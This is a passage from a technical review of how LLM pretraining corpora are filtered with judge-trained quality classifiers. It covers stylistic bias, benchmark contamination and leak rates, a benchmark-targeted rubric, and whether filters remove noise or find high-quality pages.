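The preference for style might have come from the judge, or it might have arisen in the student models themselves. To investigate, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students from a language processing course to grade 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt, with three people grading each page. Their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer model than the one that graded FineWeb-Edu's pages.

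This figure is weak evidence of how generous the judge is with ordinary web pages. The 100 pages came from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, which are the pages on which the classifier is least reliable. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also spread the sample evenly over the judge's grades, so it contains far more 4s and 5s than the web does. Any error on a page graded 5 must be an overrating, because 5 is the top grade. The judge's average grade was 1.3 across FineWeb-Edu's held-out pages, while an evenly spread sample averages 2.5. Human grades on such a sample would therefore fall back towards 1.3 even if the judge made no systematic error over the whole web.

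The figure also cannot show whether people share the preference for Wikipedia style, because the paper does not compare human grades for the two versions of a page. It does not report the judge's grades for both versions either, so it is unclear how much of the effect the students learned from Llama's grades and how much they added.

### Should a better-organised page score higher?

Some of the rise in scores follows from FineWeb-Edu's rubric, whose higher points require coherent and clear writing. A muddled explanation of photosynthesis should therefore gain a point when someone reorganizes it.

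Some evidence also suggests that tidier pages are better training text. Nvidia and the German developers in *From Data to Device* both got better results after rewriting low-scoring pages. But Nvidia's gain was modest, and one of the German prompts let the rewriting model add content, so the German gain may not have come from better organisation.

The tea review is a different case, since no arrangement of its facts would make it useful in a school. Good organisation should substantially raise a page's score only if the page contains something worth teaching. FineWeb-Edu's scale mixes organisation and content in nearly every point, while CuraWeb's rubric grades them separately. Developers could check a rubric like CuraWeb's with the same experiment, because rewriting a page should raise its writing grade without changing its knowledge grade. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested only classifiers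 that return a single score.

### Thirty-five exam questions among 100,000 pages

Style also matters for exam scores, because exam questions have their own style. Godey and colleagues planted 35 documents among 99,965 FineWeb pages, each containing an exam question, its answer choices and the solution. Fifteen of the questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K and ten from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents: FineWeb-Edu's student classifier, the *DataComp-LM* classifier, an older textbook classifier used for the first OLMo models, and Gaperon's own.

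The *DataComp-LM* classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's student also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. Gaperon's classifier did not clearly rank them above other text. The classifiers known for producing better benchmark results generally ranked the questions higher.

Suppose ten pages in a corpus of a million each contain a leaked exam question. If a filter keeps the top 50,000 pages and all ten leaks are among them, their share rises from one page in 100,000 to one in 5,000. Each leaked question then appears 20 times as often in a training run with a fixed number of tokens, and the model may memorize the answer.

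Godey and colleagues attribute the rankings to the classifiers' training. The *DataComp-LM* classifier was trained on answered instructions and Reddit explanations, which resemble a question followed by a short solution, and FineWeb-Edu's prompt favours school material with exercises. The strongest effect came from the *DataComp-LM* classifier, which was trained without a rubric. The sample is small, and the planted documents were cleaner than real leaks, which usually appear among menus and advertisements.

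### How much leaked questions raise scores

Real leaks are common. Godey and colleagues found a quiz website that had published much of MMLU's electrical engineering section with answers and explanations, and pages from that site are in the *DataComp-LM* corpus. They found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which includes that corpus, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for finding exact phrases in web-scale text, reports that 27.7% of MMLU's entries and about a third of ARC's are contaminated in the *DataComp-LM* corpus, while GSM8K and HumanEval are relatively clean. Rates for most benchmarks were lower in an unfiltered crawl from January 2025. This could be because filters concentrate leaks, but the filtered *DataComp-LM* corpus is also larger and covers a decade of crawls.

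A page can overlap with a benchmark question without containing its answer. Some MMLU questions begin with general phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?", which match many unrelated pages. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports a search for shared runs of 13 words between training text and twelve benchmarks. For nine of them, the share of questions with a match was under 0.3% in every corpus sample. The other three were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), SciQ and MMLU, which matched most often in FineWeb-Edu. The overlap came from encyclopedic passages that the questions and the corpus share, not from leaked answers.

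Godey and colleagues compared models' scores on the MMLU questions they had found in OLMo 2's data with their scores on the rest. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the questions it had probably seen. If memorization explained the whole gap, the leaks would have added about 0.24 × 6.2, or 1.5 points, to its MMLU score. But the gap was 8.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.2 for Gaperon's own 8-billion-parameter model, neither of which trained on OLMo 2's data. Either the leaked questions are easier, or the same quiz pages were also in the other models' training data.

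Godey and colleagues also continued training their 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture that deliberately included the test questions of many benchmarks. The model needed a mixture with 16% test questions to match the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, and even at 75% it did not get every answer right. Its writing was rated worse. Leaked questions make up a far smaller share of ordinary web data, so they probably explain little of a ten-point gain on MMLU. A filter that prefers pages in exam format could still raise a model's exam scores without any leak, by giving it more practice with that format.

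The usual remedy is to search for the questions and delete the pages that contain them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes scanning all of its models' training data against 208 benchmarks and deleting matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. In the worst source, 0.026% of documents matched. The scan misses paraphrased and translated questions, which is a problem for any corpus that includes rewritten pages. Nvidia, for example, rewrites the pages in its highest quality bucket, where a filter would concentrate leaked questions.

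Godey and colleagues decided against such a clean-up for their own models, since they would have to compare them with models whose developers had not done one. They describe the dilemma as a game in which each developer chooses c, the level of benchmark text in its data. A developer gains m for each unit by which c exceeds its rivals' average and loses α for each unit through worse writing. Contaminating at all costs a fixed γ, and the expected penalty for detection is βp(c), where p(c) is the chance of detection. If m is no larger than α, nobody contaminates. If m is larger and the gain covers the costs, every developer settles at the level where

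βp′(c) = m − α.

This condition doesn't depend on the rivals' choices, so one developer's restraint doesn't change what is best for the others. The level would fall if detection were easier or if leaks helped less on the benchmarks.

### A rubric that names the exams

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues at BluBridge Research (2025) deliberately favor exam-like pages in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. One of their prompts has Llama 3.3 70B grade pages from 0 to 5 on how much they would improve results on nine named benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Pages that get a 4 or 5 explain things step by step, in at least 300 characters of teaching material. Pages under 200 characters, bare lists and code without explanation usually get a 0 or 1. Another instruction has Llama judge whether the page would help a model answer "benchmark-style questions".

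Gowtham and colleagues trained a classifier using pages graded 3 or higher as good examples. To compare it with three other classifiers, they trained a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens selected by each. They averaged the results over nine tests, counting the two parts of ARC separately, and all of them are named in the prompt.

| How the classifier learned what to keep | Average score |
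|---|---|
| Similarity to benchmark questions (BETR) | 53.8% |
| *DataComp-LM*'s recipe | 51.37% |
| Llama's grades with the benchmark rubric | 51.28% |
| Examples from existing high-, middle- and low-quality corpora | 49.48% |

Naming the exams in the prompt gave no advantage over *DataComp-LM*'s recipe. BETR, which Gowtham and colleagues adopted, targets the exams more directly. It compares each page's embedding with those of questions from the benchmarks' training sets and treats the closest tenth of pages as good examples. It beat *DataComp-LM*'s recipe by 2.4 points, about the same as the finished corpus's lead over the *DataComp-LM* corpus.

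All of these comparisons use benchmarks that the method was built to resemble, so they cannot show whether the selected pages are better for anything else. Gowtham and colleagues did not remove benchmark questions from their corpus. They suggest that showing the model five worked examples before each question reduces the risk from leaked questions, but those examples would not stop a model from recalling an answer it had already seen.

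### Removing bad pages or finding good ones

Gowtham and colleagues use their rubric to search for the best pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues at Apple, suggests that this may be the wrong aim. They studied classifiers that use no judge or rubric and are trained instead on a reference set, such as OpenOrca (instructions with model-written answers). They tried several such sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scored part of a web corpus.

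Accuracy on ARC-Easy mostly improved as the selection became stricter, but beyond a certain strictness the models got worse at predicting the reference texts. With OpenOrca, models trained on the strictest selections did worse at this than models trained on the whole unfiltered corpus. Developers of such filters usually assume that accuracy improves because the selected pages resemble the reference set, but then predictions of the reference texts should have improved too.

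The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. If it trains on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, its ideal score for a page is

p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web)),

where each p is the probability of such a page in that collection. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of both collections. Its score is 0.5. Another kind makes up 0.5% of the reference set and 0.05% of the web, and its score is 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. The classifier ranks the second kind higher although it is four times rarer in the reference set, because it is so unusual on the web. Selection of this kind moves away from typical web pages as much as it moves towards the reference texts.

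Nait Saada and colleagues then tested the score against a stricter definition of quality, under which training on cleaner text should help a model predict messy text better than training on the messy text itself. This mostly held when they made text messy by shuffling its words, but not when they grouped pages by the classifier's score. Models trained on average pages predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5% did. They recommend using such filters to remove bad pages at scale, not to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

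That advice fits the prediction results better than the exam results, because ARC-Easy scores mostly kept rising as the selection got smaller. In another experiment, a model trained on the top 1% of pages from a second round of filtering scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained on the top 20% from the first round. Nait Saada and colleagues present this as evidence that filtering can beat a large reference set, but that evidence is weaker than it looks because the second selection was also far stricter.

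One classifier learned to score short pages higher because its reference texts, from OpenOrca, are shorter than typical web pages. Changing the lengths of the reference texts did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the ordinary web pages in the training set were about as short as the reference texts. A classifier built on another reference set, KnowledgePile, did not show the bias.

The best share of pages to keep is less clear. Nait Saada and colleagues state in a heading that it varies with the amount of computation used for training, but in the text below they report no clear trend after accounting for noise. They contrast this with the results of Mizrahi and colleagues, who devised BETR and did find a dependence, and they suspect that extrapolation in that study explains the difference. In Reflection's tests, larger models did best with a looser selection, which supports a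 dependence on scale, but those tests used a classifier trained on a judge's verdicts.

The argument about ratios does not directly apply to students trained with a rubric, because they learn to predict a grade rather than to tell two collections apart. They score a page higher for being rare on the web only if the judge's grades happen to favour rare pages. They can still learn shortcuts, though, because they can use any feature that correlates with high grades. The rewriting study suggests that encyclopedic style is one such feature. Length could be another, and Blu-WERP's rubric includes it.

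Results from rubric-based filters give mixed support to the advice to remove bad pages. The German developers lost nothing with a looser threshold, but Nvidia's top bucket did much better than the others. Removing bad pages also requires a score that separates them from dull ones, but according to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, the scores from FineWeb-Edu's student model and the *DataComp-LM* classifier barely distinguish among low-quality pages.

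### A prompt for general quality

Godey and colleagues changed the judge's criteria and left out teaching. Their prompt tells Llama 3.1 70B to grade each page low, medium or high based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience. The judge graded 250,000 French and 250,000 English pages, and a small multilingual model learned to reproduce the grades from the first 512 tokens of a page.

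The judge rated 25% of 10,000 test pages "high", and the student gave the same label to 77% of those. That recall is higher than the 62% of FineWeb-Edu's student, but the standard here is looser and so easier to copy. Keeping only documents labelled "high" left 1.9 trillion of 4.7 trillion English tokens, so Godey and colleagues also made a stricter selection of the top 10% of documents.

They compared the selections by training models of 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. Training on the top 10% gave about the same average score on five common-sense and science tests as training on FineWeb-Edu, and both beat training on the unfiltered text. This is the best evidence for their remedy, because a filter that doesn't favour exam questions matched one that does.

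The full-sized models are harder to interpret. The figures below are percentages for Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, before Godey and colleagues deliberately added benchmark data, and for two other models of similar size.

| Model | English average | French average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 8B | 68.0 | 65.3 | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 77.7 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 65.7 | 65.3 |

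Gaperon did better when Llama 3.3 70B compared the models' continuations of stories, French financial news, book summaries and new research abstracts. The judge clearly preferred a slightly later version of the 8-billion-parameter model on both French collections, and rated it above OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 on the abstracts. Godey and colleagues conclude that filtering for general quality improves writing more than exam results. But the judge of the writing belongs to the same model family as the judge of the training pages, and both graded coherence and grammar, so shared tendencies in how they grade may explain some of the preference.

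The English exam scores are also a poor test of Gaperon's own classifier. The 8-billion-parameter model's full training run included 1.08 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu but only 0.26 trillion tokens from the English pages that the classifier ranked in the top 10%. The classifier mattered more for French, where it helped to choose 1.2 trillion tokens.

Godey and colleagues doubt that the weak scores owe much to other possible causes, such as the way they packed documents together or their frequent changes to the mixture. The results of their largest model give reason to think that other causes did matter. With 24 billion parameters and nearly the same sources, it scored 51.6% on MMLU, no better than the model a third of its size. It had trained on about half as many tokens, at a very low learning rate, and its scores were still rising when the computing budget ran out.
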